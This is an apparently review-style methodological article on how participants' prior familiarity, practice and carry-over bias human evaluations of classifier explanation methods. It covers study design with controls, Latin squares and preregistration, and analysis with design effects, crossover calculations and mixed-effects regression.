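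Ford and Keane also varied which numerals came first, and the order made no difference. People apparently gained no measurable advantage on one set of numerals from making twenty-one judgements on the other. This counts against a large practice effect within a short session, at least for a task as simple as comparing images.

### When earlier knowledge is wrong

People can also be familiar with false claims. In *Ask to Know More*, Dai, Xiong and Hsu (2022) showed Mechanical Turk workers false claims, such as that Black Panther is exclusively a comic book, and asked whether they had already seen or heard each one. Before showing explanations of why the claim was false, they also asked whether it was true. In their second survey, people judged the claim true in 416 of the 480 responses (87%) where they recognised it, but in only 136 of the 485 (28%) where they did not.

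This difference doesn't prove that exposure caused the mistakes, since people may think they have heard a claim because it sounds true. But it shows why k should not include everything that feels familiar. In a survey on film reviews, a fan who remembers that a film was popular might label a hostile review of it as positive, while someone who had never heard of the film would have only the explanation to rely on.

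Dai and colleagues also asked people which of three explanations was best. One identified what would have to change for the claim to be correct, and the other two summarised the evidence. People chose the first kind in about 41% of the responses where they recognised the claim and in about 47% of the others. Familiarity changed the size of its lead, but it came first in both groups. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that compare methods, although it concerns people's preferences and not whether they answer correctly.

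### Improvement without any explanation

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how much people improve at a task without explanations. Participants chose the age at which a person should start drawing an American state pension, given that person's lifespan, marital status and benefit level. Starting later increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. An online calculator supplied the best age for each case.

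The 189 participants formed three groups of 63. Everyone did 10 practice cases and saw the right answer after each one. The first group received nothing more. The second also received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but only repeat what people already know, for example that a couple's ages and lifespans together determine the best time to file. The third received "actionable" explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All groups then took a test of 10 new cases without explanations. The table shows how far their answers were from the best filing age.

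| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years | −11.3% |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 years | 3.05 years | −9.3% |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years | −14.5% |

The group with actionable explanations reduced its error by 0.43 years, and the group without explanations reduced its error by 0.36 years. A study that tested only the actionable group, before and after, would have attributed the whole improvement to the explanations, although most of it occurred without them. This comparison may understate the explanations' effect, because they may already have helped people during practice, when the actionable group made smaller errors than the others. In the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group without explanations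 was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although it earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy.

The drop of 11.3% may not be a pure practice effect. The test cases were new and could have been easier, and only the test paid a bonus for accuracy, which may have made people try harder. Shymanski and colleagues did not report whether the drop is statistically significant. Participants also learned the right answer after every practice case, which people in a label survey often don't. The result shows that a sizeable improvement can occur without explanations, but 11.3% can't be subtracted from the results of other studies as a correction for practice. It adds to the suspicion that practice explains part of the gains in Hase and Bansal's tests.

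Researchers can't avoid the problem by collecting ratings instead, because familiarity can raise ratings too. In the pension study, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Ford and Keane's participants rated explanations of correct labels as more helpful for Arabic numerals than for Kannada (4.77 versus 4.37 out of 5), although they needed little help to read Arabic numerals. People seem to give explanations some of the credit when they find a task easy.

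### Repeated ability tests

Studies of ability tests offer much more data on repetition. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined results from 174 samples in 122 studies, in which people took a test up to four times. It found that scores rose until the third test and then levelled off, according to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*.

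These studies express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review that draws on several such analyses, gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. More than half of the gain remains when the questions are new, which suggests that people benefit from practice as well as from remembering answers. If the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones. Gains are larger when the interval between tests is short, but still noticeable after several years.

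Suppose a label-accuracy survey has 20 questions and an average score of 60%. Luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and real differences between readers might bring it to 15. A gain of 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations would then be about 3 points, and a gain of 0.37 to 0.42 about 6 points. Either gain would be enough to reverse a 1-point lead, such as LIME's over L2X in the published results of Vo and colleagues, but not method B's 10-point lead in the example.

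The gains vary between studies. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* followed 203 people over three sessions and found an improvement of about two thirds of a standard deviation each time. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* estimated a gain of two fifths of a standard deviation for applicants in Australia and New Zealand who took an admission test a second time. It also cites a Belgian study in which applicants gained a third of a standard deviation on a test of scientific knowledge and half a standard deviation on an ability test. Applicants have strong reasons to study between attempts, so their gains don't come only from having seen the test before.

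A label survey could show larger or smaller gains than an ability test. Ability tests often contain puzzles for which people can discover a strategy, while matching four keywords to a class leaves less to discover. But a label survey usually has only a few classes, and these stay the same from one round to the next. If the April survey uses new pages with the same classifier and classes, it may be closer to a test with surface changes than to a truly different version. The 3 to 6 points are therefore a rough guide to the effect of repetition. They do not include carry-over, because people who repeat an ability test do not receive explanations from a competing method in between.

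### Returning under another condition

A rise in everyone's score matters less than a change in the difference between methods. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, studied differences between conditions in psychology experiments. Participants completed 12 tasks online and repeated them a few days, a week or a month later. Some were in the same condition both times, and others switched.

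*Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, a summary of the study from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the average effect size (the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation) fell from 0.82 the first time to 0.63 the second, a reduction of 23%. It fell most for people who had switched conditions. Chandler and colleagues found no direct evidence of why this happened, but suggested practice, further thought about the tasks and a motivation to respond in a certain way as possible reasons.

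Switching conditions resembles what the students do when they see one explanation method in March and another in April. In the k formula, the gap between two methods shrinks by the share k, so a 23% reduction would correspond to a k of about 0.23, slightly above the 0.2 at which method A overtakes B in the example. The comparison is only approximate because effect sizes are not percentage points, and because the experiments measured how people's judgements responded to different conditions rather than how many labels they got right.

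In *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017) found no such reduction. They ran nine well-known experiments on Mechanical Turk and invited the same people back three or four days later. In one experiment, people responded to the middle letter in a row, which they did faster for AAAAA than for AAEAA. In each experiment, 80 returning participants saw the same materials again and 80 saw new ones. All nine effects were as large the second time as the first, whether the materials were old or new.

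People often responded faster in the second round, so they had learned something, but the difference between the conditions stayed the same. Zwaan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. Participants could not easily tell what the experiments were about, and each person experienced every condition within a session, so any improvement applied to all conditions.

If every student in a label survey sees both explanation methods in each session, a general improvement will raise the scores of both methods, as in the experiments by Zwaan and colleagues. But students are trying to find the right answer to each question, so remembered answers and earlier explanations help them directly, whereas remembering one row of letters does not help anyone respond to the next. For a survey that tests one method per round, the results of Chandler and colleagues are probably the more relevant warning.

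### The order of a model's mistakes

Two experiments on explanations give less cause for concern. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to correct an image classifier's explanations. The participants did not know that the classifier was fictional. Each blurred photo contained a face, and a box supposedly showed where the classifier had found it. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the face.

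In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photos, and the classifier's box was correct in 60% of them. One group saw most of the mistakes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. On average, the participants' own boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face area in every group. Pesenti and colleagues found a clear effect of order only when the photo was difficult and the classifier's box was wrong. In those cases, people who had seen most of the mistakes early agreed with the classifier slightly less. Their boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other groups.

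In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photos. In the first session, the classifier's boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the classifier had learned from users' feedback, and the second session was identical for everyone. Average accuracy in that session was 78% in all three groups. When Pesenti and colleagues separated correct boxes from wrong ones, they found a difference of only a point or two. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the classifier.

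These large studies suggest that people's first impressions of a classifier have little influence on their later answers. Pesenti and colleagues contrast them with Nourani and colleagues (2021), who found that people who saw a system succeed at the start relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Participants in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. The newer experiments are better evidence for tasks in which people work through a fixed series of items.

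The experiments provide little evidence about memory or practice. All groups handled the same number of photos, so a practice effect would have raised all their scores equally, and no one compared people who had seen the photos before with people who had not. People can also easily recognise a face without knowing anything about the classifier, whereas carry-over needs an explanation that teaches them something they can use later. The experiments count against large effects from the order of a model's mistakes, but they did not test what happens when students return to the same dataset in April.

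### Readers who built the system

Some studies recruit people who have gone through all four routes. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chat system that answers questions about text classifiers. They used six participants to test whether its explanations help people predict a classifier's output. Four were among the paper's authors, and the other two were students who had already explored the system earlier in the study.

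Each participant received nine texts, three from each of three datasets, and saw one explanation after another until they felt ready to predict the classifier's label. Accuracy was lowest, at 84%, for explanations that showed how a small change can mislead the classifier, and highest, at 95%, for reasons written in ordinary language. The study did not report participants' accuracy without explanations.

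These percentages are almost impossible to interpret. Two of the datasets have only two labels, so a participant who already knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 85% on them. Participants could also do well just by recognising the true label, because the classifiers were right about 72% and 81% of the time on these two datasets. The authors knew the datasets, classifiers and explanation methods before they began, and nobody can tell how much this affected the scores.

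The differences between the types of explanation are just as uncertain. Participants looked at about four explanations before each prediction, and Feldhus and colleagues counted the result for every explanation that a participant had used and rated. If the second explanation revealed the answer, the first also got credit, which is carry-over within a single question. The study also had only 54 predictions, from six people with nine texts each. It is a useful trial of the system by people who know it well, but its scores do not show how a newcomer would do.

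### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have asked the same people to repeat a survey of class explanations on the same datasets and measured how their label accuracy changed. The size of the familiarity effect in such surveys is therefore inferred from other kinds of tasks.

Shen and Huang's experiments with saliency maps illustrate why scores from existing studies can't supply the missing evidence. When many workers took part in both conditions, accuracy was higher and the difference between conditions was smaller (8 points instead of 10) than with separate groups, as the k formula predicts. But the sets of photos also differed, and easier photos would produce the same pattern. To separate the effect of earlier exposure from that of easier photos, researchers need returning participants and newcomers to answer the same questions.

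Based on the ability tests, a gain of a few points seems plausible for people who merely repeat the task. The gain could be considerably larger if an earlier round revealed the right answers or used an explanation method that showed people how the classifier works. Much also depends on how many answers people still remember when they return, which will differ between a survey with 20 striking film reviews and one with 500 similar product pages.

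## Designing a survey that controls for familiarity

Researchers can control for familiarity by choosing people who haven't taken an earlier survey, controlling which explanations and items each person sees, and having comparable people answer the same questions without help. They should first define who counts as new and exclude or record everyone else. They should then assign methods and items to people, add control groups, run pilots, and register their plan before collecting the final data.

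### Who counts as new

For the web-page classifier, a newcomer is someone who has never seen the survey's pages, its list of classes or any explanation of the classifier. Online workers have often taken other label surveys, but this does little harm if each person tests one method, because random assignment spreads the experienced workers roughly evenly across the methods. Everyone has some general knowledge of recipes, so there the team can only report whom it recruited, such as students or cooks.

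Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, excluded anyone who had taken part in one of their earlier studies. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, excluded anyone who had been in an earlier experiment with the same online game. Such a rule covers only the surveys a team knows about. Many teams use the same public datasets, so a worker may already have labelled the same film reviews for another university.

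If the pool is too small to turn anyone away, as when a survey needs radiologists, the team should record which surveys each person has taken, when they took them, which method each survey used, and whether it revealed the answers.

Returning participants can also be used to measure the familiarity effect, a measurement missing from the literature. Suppose a team recruits 200 students in March, picks 100 at random for the March survey and asks the others to wait. In April all 200 answer the same questions with randomly assigned methods. The difference in April accuracy between the two groups estimates the familiarity effect, provided that similar numbers and kinds of students drop out of each. If half of the April pages also appeared in March, the team can separate the effect of remembering pages from the effect of practice.

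### Three ways to assign methods

A survey can have each person test one method. In a crossover design, each person tests several methods, with different items for each method. In a before-and-after test, each person answers the same items twice, first without an explanation and then with one.

These assignments differ greatly in the number of people they require. Take a survey with 20 questions per method, where individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and luck alone would produce 11. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level, for which the standard formula uses a factor of 7.85:

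people per method, separate groups = 2 × 7.85 × 15² / 10² ≈ 36

people in total, crossover = 2 × 7.85 × 11² / 10² ≈ 19

The crossover needs fewer people because a reader who does well with one method tends to do well with the other. When the team subtracts one of a reader's scores from the other, much of the effect of her skill cancels out. The calculation assumes that it cancels completely, so that the differences vary between readers only by chance.

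| Assignment | People for one comparison | Questions per person | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method per person | 72 | 20 | Groups differ by chance or lose different people |
| Crossover, new items for each method | 19 | 40 | Carry-over between methods |
| Before and after, no control group | 19 | 40 | Practice looks like an effect of the explanation |
| Before and after, with control group | up to 76 | 40 | The first attempt changes how people use the explanation |

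The last row is an upper limit. If people mostly repeat their first answers, their gains vary less and the team needs fewer participants.

Online workers are cheap enough that recruiting 50 fewer rarely justifies the risk of carry-over. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid about $70 for a 50-participant study in *HIVE*, a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers on people. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on pilots, software and two studies, and estimated that comparing one method with their baseline would cost £1,400. Radiologists cost more, so recruiting fewer of them may be worth the risk.

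### One method per person: Two4Two

Sixt and colleagues built Two4Two, a generator that makes pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has it moved outwards. In some pictures the legs are in between, and the animal's colour then gives an extra clue to its class. The shape of the blocks also tends to differ between the animals.

Because the generator can change one attribute at a time, the team could measure which attributes their classifier had learned to use. Changing the legs flipped its prediction in 42% of cases, colour in 7%, block shape in 4% and background in 3%. Shape flipped only slightly more predictions than background, but it shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction, whereas the effect of the background was random. The team therefore listed legs, colour and shape as relevant in the answer key, and background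 and posture as irrelevant. Participants had to judge each of these five attributes. This task differs from naming a label but raises the same design problems.

The main experiment randomly assigned each of 240 people to one of three explanations. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the classifier was. The second explanation used counterfactuals, series of pictures in which an animal changes gradually and the prediction changes with it. The third showed concepts that an algorithm had found inside the classifier, as example pictures with highlighted regions. Accuracy was 81% with the baseline and 85% with counterfactuals, which was not a significant difference. It was 32% with concepts, where guessing gives 50%.

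A crossover design, in which each participant sees all three explanations, would have been a poor choice here because the explanations described the same classifier. Anyone who noticed the role of colour from one explanation would already have known the answer when shown the next.

Separate groups can still become unequal if the team removes more people from one than from another. Sixt and colleagues excluded participants whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 of 80 in the baseline group, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. A confusing explanation can cause such answers, so excluding them may make the explanation look better than it is. If the excluded people had been kept and had scored 50%, the baseline would have averaged 77.3% and counterfactuals 76.7%, reversing their order. Concepts would still have come last by a wide margin.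 Where possible, a team should exclude people for failures that occur before they see the explanation under test.

### A Latin square for three methods

In a crossover, the team has to keep the order of the methods from determining the result. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) describes a small exploratory study in which 14 students used explanations to estimate a model's house-price predictions. Everyone started with the same type of explanation and then tried one to three others. Scores from this design would have compared beginners on the first type with practised users on the rest. Bo and colleagues did not report scores because the experimenters had helped participants. They used the sessions to learn how people read the explanations.

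A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. The plan below combines two Latin squares, one for three methods (P, Q and R) and one for three sets of items.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | P with set 1 | Q with set 2 | R with set 3 |
| Group 2 | Q with set 3 | R with set 1 | P with set 2 |
| Group 3 | R with set 2 | P with set 3 | Q with set 1 |

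The team randomly assigns the same number of people to each of the three groups. Each method appears once in every round, once with every set and once in every group. If practice adds 5 points in round 2 and 8 in round 3, each method gains 4.3 points on average. An easy set of items or a group of unusually good readers also helps all three methods equally.

Carry-over can still distort the comparison. Suppose newcomers score 60% with P and 50% with both Q and R. P shows people that the classifier relies on the footer of one cooking site, and anyone who has learned this scores 12 points higher with Q or R afterwards. Q follows P in groups 1 and 3, so its average rises to 58%. R follows P only in group 1, so it averages 54%. Q then appears better than R although they are equally good, and P's lead over Q shrinks from 10 points to 2.

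Adding three groups that go through the same rows in reverse order would solve part of the problem. Q and R would then each follow P in three of six groups and average 56%, so the false difference between them would disappear. But P's lead over both would be 4 points instead of 10, because people learn about the footer only from P and can then use that knowledge with Q and R.

Only the first round is free of carry-over. The team can analyse it separately as a study with one method per person, but it contains only a third of the answers. A pause between rounds does little to prevent carry-over, since a student who has understood the footer will probably still remember it the following week.

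New items also protect less against familiarity when explanations describe a class than when they describe a single prediction, because a keyword list for recipes describes the same classifier no matter which pages are shown with it. If possible, each set of items should therefore have its own classifier, trained on different data and classes, and every method should explain all three classifiers. What people learn about one classifier then helps them little with the next, although they still get better at reading keyword lists.

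### A second look at the same items

Sun, Wang and colleagues used a before-and-after test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). Their system, ECO-Concept, learns its own concepts while learning to classify texts, and a language model checks whether people are likely to understand the concepts. They compared it with three other concept-based methods on beer reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics.

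The test used 20 texts from each dataset and 24 online workers. The workers first classified the texts without explanations, then received one method's explanations and predicted the model's output. Each question received three answers, so each score for a method in the table is based on about 60 answers.

| | Beer reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |
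| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |

Participants scored higher with all four explanation methods than with no explanation. But in the round with explanations, they were also reading the texts for the second time, and the question had changed from what the right class was to what the model would predict.

The models were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so someone who knew every true label would match a model at most 90% of the time. On beer reviews, three methods exceeded 90%, so people must have learned something about the model's mistakes from the explanations. They may only have worked out the model's prediction from the explanation, since they could see how much each concept counted towards each class. On AG News, no method reached 90%, so people could in principle have achieved any of these scores by reading the articles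 more carefully the second time.

A control group could show how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with the texts. Its members would classify the same texts, then look at them again and predict the model's output, without explanations either time. If their accuracy on AG News rose from 71% to 77%, explanations would account for only about 1.5 of the 7.5 points gained with ProtoTEx and Concept-Shap, and about 10 of the 16 gained with ECO-Concept. The same kind of group would show whether practice affected the results of Hase and Bansal's tests.

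The control group would have to be larger than the groups in this study, because even if all 60 answers were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. With enough participants, the team could add another group that sees the explanations on first reading, to test whether the first attempt changes how people use them.

### Invented and unfamiliar material

Researchers can also choose items that nobody has prior knowledge of. Kuhl and colleagues used a game called Alien Zoo, in which players choose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed to a pack of aliens. A model then predicts how much the pack grows or shrinks. The growth depends on two of the plants, and players can't know this in advance.

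The 161 participants formed four groups and played 12 rounds. After every second round, one group saw a diet that would have worked better, another saw one that would have worked worse, and a third saw both. The control group saw only its past choices. All four groups ended up with larger packs, but the control group improved least. The group that saw better diets was significantly ahead of the control group from the fourth round on.

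Alien Zoo kept out prior knowledge, but people could still learn during the game. The size of a player's alien pack overstates how much they learned, because a player who finds a decent diet early and sticks to it gets more aliens every round without learning anything new. Label surveys avoid this problem if they report accuracy for each round separately.

HIVE used real photos but made prior knowledge hard to apply. Many photos showed bird species that only experts can tell apart, and the screen didn't name the predicted classes. Each of its 19 studies had 50 participants. In the main task, participants saw a photo with four predictions and an explanation for each, and had to pick the correct prediction. With GradCAM, which highlights the regions of a photo that contribute to a prediction, participants were 71% accurate on birds the model had classified correctly and 26% accurate on birds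 it had misclassified. Guessing would give about 25%.

Text is harder to make unfamiliar, because readers always have associations with English words. One solution is to plant a rule, for instance by training a classifier on pages whose labels depend on the footer instead of the topic. Readers who rely on what they know about a topic, such as recipes, will then often be wrong, and the team knows which rule a good explanation should reveal.

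Success with aliens or unnamed birds may be weak evidence about real use. Kim, Meister and colleagues concede that their setup is far from real use, and that an ideal test would involve bird experts or other actual users. Kuhl and colleagues say they needed an abstract task to isolate the effect of the explanations, and that the results should be confirmed in other domains. Sixt and colleagues argue that Two4Two reproduces a difficulty of real images. An animal's colour and shape occupy the same place, so a highlighted region can't show which of them matters. A method that fails for this reason would probably also fail on photos with the same difficulty.

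This last reply is convincing for failures whose cause is known. It doesn't show that a method that works on abstract animals will help a doctor, who brings knowledge to the explanation and may use it quite differently. Invented material is therefore most useful for comparing methods. Before recommending the method that did best, a team should repeat the comparison with real data and its intended users.

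### What each control rules out

A group without explanations shows how well people do with subject knowledge, clues in the items and practice alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations make people feel they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on how well they do in tests. So a team can't assume its explanations help.

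Such a group may also improve over time, as it did in the pension study. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people could predict an image classifier's output over three sessions. People who saw example images and predictions but no explanations improved from 56% to 63% on huskies and wolves and from 70% to 79% on leaves, but stayed at 59% on two kinds of fox.

The control group needs the same scoring rules as the others. After the Alien Zoo game, Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants had mattered and dropped everyone who answered "I do not know". The control group then scored 6.7 out of 10, and the group that had seen better diets scored 6.6. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that mainly the best-informed and most confident control participants remained, because many of the others had said they didn't know.

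Without class names or explanations, people in HIVE would have had nothing to choose between, so Kim, Meister and colleagues compared their results with chance. That comparison accounts only for blind guessing. A participant might instead always pick the heatmap that covers the bird most neatly, without understanding the model. The researchers found no meaningful link between people's choices and how well the heatmaps located the object, so this shortcut probably didn't drive the results, though others might have.

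An uninformative explanation, such as random words from the pages, controls for these shortcuts more broadly. Because it has the same format and length as the real one, it also controls for any improvement that comes only from having more to read and spending more time on each item. If the survey shows class names, the team should add a list of words that people wrote from the names alone, such as *flour, oven, simmer, tablespoon* for recipes. An explanation that doesn't beat this list on items the model got wrong has probably taught readers nothing about the classifier.

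A knowledge pretest shows whether one group knew more about the subject than another. It should use different items from the main survey and give no feedback, or it will create the familiarity it is supposed to measure. It has to come before the explanations, since people could learn the answers from them. The pretest alone can't show how much of the score came from prior knowledge.

Finally, the team can ask people whether they have seen the items or taken a similar survey before, which may identify those who took part in another team's study. The team should ask this at the end and promise that the answer won't affect payment, because people who fear losing their fee have a reason to deny having seen the items. Some people will also think they recognise items they have never seen. To estimate how many, the team can mix in a few newly written items that nobody outside the team has read.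 If people say they recognise 10% of the new items and 12% of the real ones, there is little sign of earlier exposure.

### Pilots and registration

Pilot studies show whether people understand the task and whether the scores leave room to show a difference. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten. They found that people's attention was limited, so they settled on 50 pictures per explanation. They also decided not to ask whether a model was fit for use, because people said yes even when they knew it was biased.

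The first full study, with 50 people, tested whether the baseline left room for improvement. Of the 43 participants left after exclusions, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognised the role of colour, so a better explanation could still help. Nothing could carry over from another method, because everyone used the same baseline and the comparison was between attributes.

A pilot may also lead a team to simplify an explanation, and the main study's results then apply to the simplified version. One method tested in HIVE, ProtoTree, explains a prediction with a decision tree of 511 nodes. The tree overwhelmed people in the pilots, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions themselves.

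To train participants, Sixt and colleagues showed them three short videos and tested their comprehension, using example explanations that revealed different biases from the ones in the study. In a label survey, practice questions on unrelated classes would similarly let people get used to the format before their answers count, without revealing anything about the classifier under test.

The team can then calculate how many people it needs. Kuhl and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment with the same game and calculated that they needed 40 people per group. If familiarity shrinks a 10-point difference to 6 points, as in the k formula's example, the team needs 98 people per method instead of 36.

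Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical tests before data collection. A team that sees the scores before deciding who counts as familiar with the data can choose, even without noticing, the definition that favours its own method. The team should therefore specify in the plan who counts as new to the data, how it will treat people who report earlier exposure, and which comparison is the main one.

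Sixt and colleagues preregistered their comparison of overall accuracy and stated that their comparison of single attributes was not preregistered. In that second comparison, counterfactuals helped people spot the role of colour, with 82% correct instead of 59%. The result remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.033), but a new study should confirm it.

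## Analysing the answers

The team should save one row for every answer. Suppose readers test two explanation methods, A and B, in two rounds with different pages. Four of the rows might look like this:

| Person | Item | Method | Round | Earlier exposure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | page 4 | A | 1 | none | 1 |
| 17 | page 31 | B | 2 | none | 1 |
| 18 | page 4 | B | 1 | March survey | 0 |
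| 18 | page 31 | A | 2 | March survey | 1 |

Round is the position within the current survey, while earlier exposure is what a person had seen before the survey began. Person 18 took the March survey, so she isn't a newcomer even in round one. If the team keeps only an average for each method, nobody can later separate newcomers from returning participants.

### What 1,000 answers are worth

Fifty people who answer 20 questions each produce 1,000 answers, but these carry less information than single answers from 1,000 people. Someone who misunderstood the task, for example, gets many questions wrong whichever explanation she sees. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) warn in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical research, that confidence intervals come out too narrow if researchers treat repeated observations of one person as if they came from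 different people.

The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers, which is 0 if people don't differ in skill and 1 if each person gets either everything right or everything wrong. With 20 questions and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 1,000 / 2.9 = 345 independent ones. For an accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 345), or about 5 percentage points. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of 3 points.

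Adding people helps much more than adding questions. If the 50 people answer 40 questions each, the effective number of answers rises only from 345 to 408, and it can never exceed 50 / 0.1 = 500. With 100 people and 20 questions each, the effective number doubles to 690.

A team can estimate r from the spread of people's scores. In the earlier example of a 20-question survey, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and luck alone would produce 11, so the design effect is roughly (15 / 11)² = 1.9 and r is about 0.05. Before it has scores, the team has to take a value from other studies. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives 0 to 0.20 as the usual range for groups such as seminar classes. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), where people rated the quality of texts, the correlation was about 0.08. In *Creating a digital poet*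 (2026), people guessed whether a human or a model had written a poem. The differences between people were effectively zero, but their guesses were close to chance, which leaves little room for differences in skill.

Answers to the same item are also correlated, because some pages are easier than others. If the team wants its result to hold for new pages as well as new people, it has to account for both correlations. Suppose 50 people answer the same 20 items, and the correlation between answers to one item is also 0.1. The design effect becomes 1 + 19 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.1 = 7.8, which leaves 128 effective answers and a margin of error of 8.5 points. Adding people would barely reduce that margin, so the team would need more pages to reduce it substantially.

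These margins apply to a single accuracy score. A comparison of two methods can be more precise if both use the same items, because item difficulty then largely cancels out, just as reader skill does in a crossover.

### A crossover worked by hand

Suppose 50 readers test A and then B (order AB), and another 50 test B and then A (order BA). If readers already know 40% of the answers by round two, the k formula gives the accuracies below.

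| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order AB | A: 50% | B: 76% |
| Order BA | B: 60% | A: 70% |

B leads by 10 points in round one and by 6 in round two, an average of 8. Mean accuracy rises from 55% to 73%, so the round effect is 18 points.

The team can also calculate the average lead from each reader's change between rounds, which removes differences in skill. Readers with order AB improve by 26 points, of which 18 come from the change of round and 8 from moving to the better method. Readers with order BA improve by only 10, because moving to the worse method reduces the 18-point gain by 8. The average lead is half the difference between the two improvements, which is 8 points.

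This calculation works even if the two groups differ in size, but pooling all the answers for each method would then give a biased result. If 60 readers had order AB and 40 had order BA, A would average 58% and B 69.6%. B's apparent lead would grow to 11.6 points because more readers tested it in the easier second round. *Crossover trials*, a textbook chapter, gives this bias as the round effect times the difference between the group sizes, divided by the total number of readers, which here is 18 × 20 / 100 = 3.6 points.

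### The same analysis as a regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle unequal groups, unfinished surveys and items of varying difficulty in a single analysis. It works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The model adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × B + b₂ × round2 + b₃ × B × round2 + person + item

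The variable B is 1 for answers given with method B and 0 for those given with method A, and round2 is 1 in round two and 0 in round one.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log-odds with method A in round one | 0.00 |
| b₁ | B's lead in round one | 0.41 |
| b₂ | Improvement with A from round one to round two | 0.85 |
| b₃ | Change in B's lead from round one to round two | −0.10 |
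| person | How much better or worse this reader is than average | varies |
| item | How much easier or harder this item is than average | varies |

The four coefficients reproduce the table of accuracies if readers and items don't vary. For instance, B in round two has log-odds of 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.10 = 1.16, which corresponds to 76%. If readers and items do vary, the coefficients describe an average reader and item, and are somewhat further from zero than coefficients calculated from the overall percentages.

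The model treats readers and items as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations whose variation it estimates. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) used simulations to show the advantages of this approach over older methods. Hase and Bansal handled the same problem with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples users and items from the data and measures how much the result changes.

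The term b₃ is the method-by-round interaction. A similar term would be useful in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), where some participants were told after each answer whether it was right and others weren't. The researchers expected only the first group to improve, so they fitted a separate regression to each group. A single regression with an interaction between feedback and time could test whether one group improved more than the other, which two separate regressions can't do.

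Regression results are easier to judge as percentages. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used random effects for participants and questions, and estimated that the log-odds of a correct answer differed by 1.34 between its experimental conditions. A difference of that size multiplies the odds by 3.8, which would raise a participant's accuracy from 50% to 79%, but from 80% to only 94%. The choice of scale also affects the interaction. In the crossover example, B's lead falls by 40% in percentage points, from 10 to 6, but only by a quarter in log-odds.

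So far the regression assumes that every reader gains equally from switching methods. A random slope lets the gain vary from person to person. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated how well they understood visual explanations of AI models with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised ratings by 0.35 points on average, but the gains had a standard deviation of 0.49. Allowing for this variation widened the confidence interval, though it still excluded zero. Readers who distrust complicated models can check the result with a paired t-test on one average rating per person and condition, which gave almost the same interval in this study.

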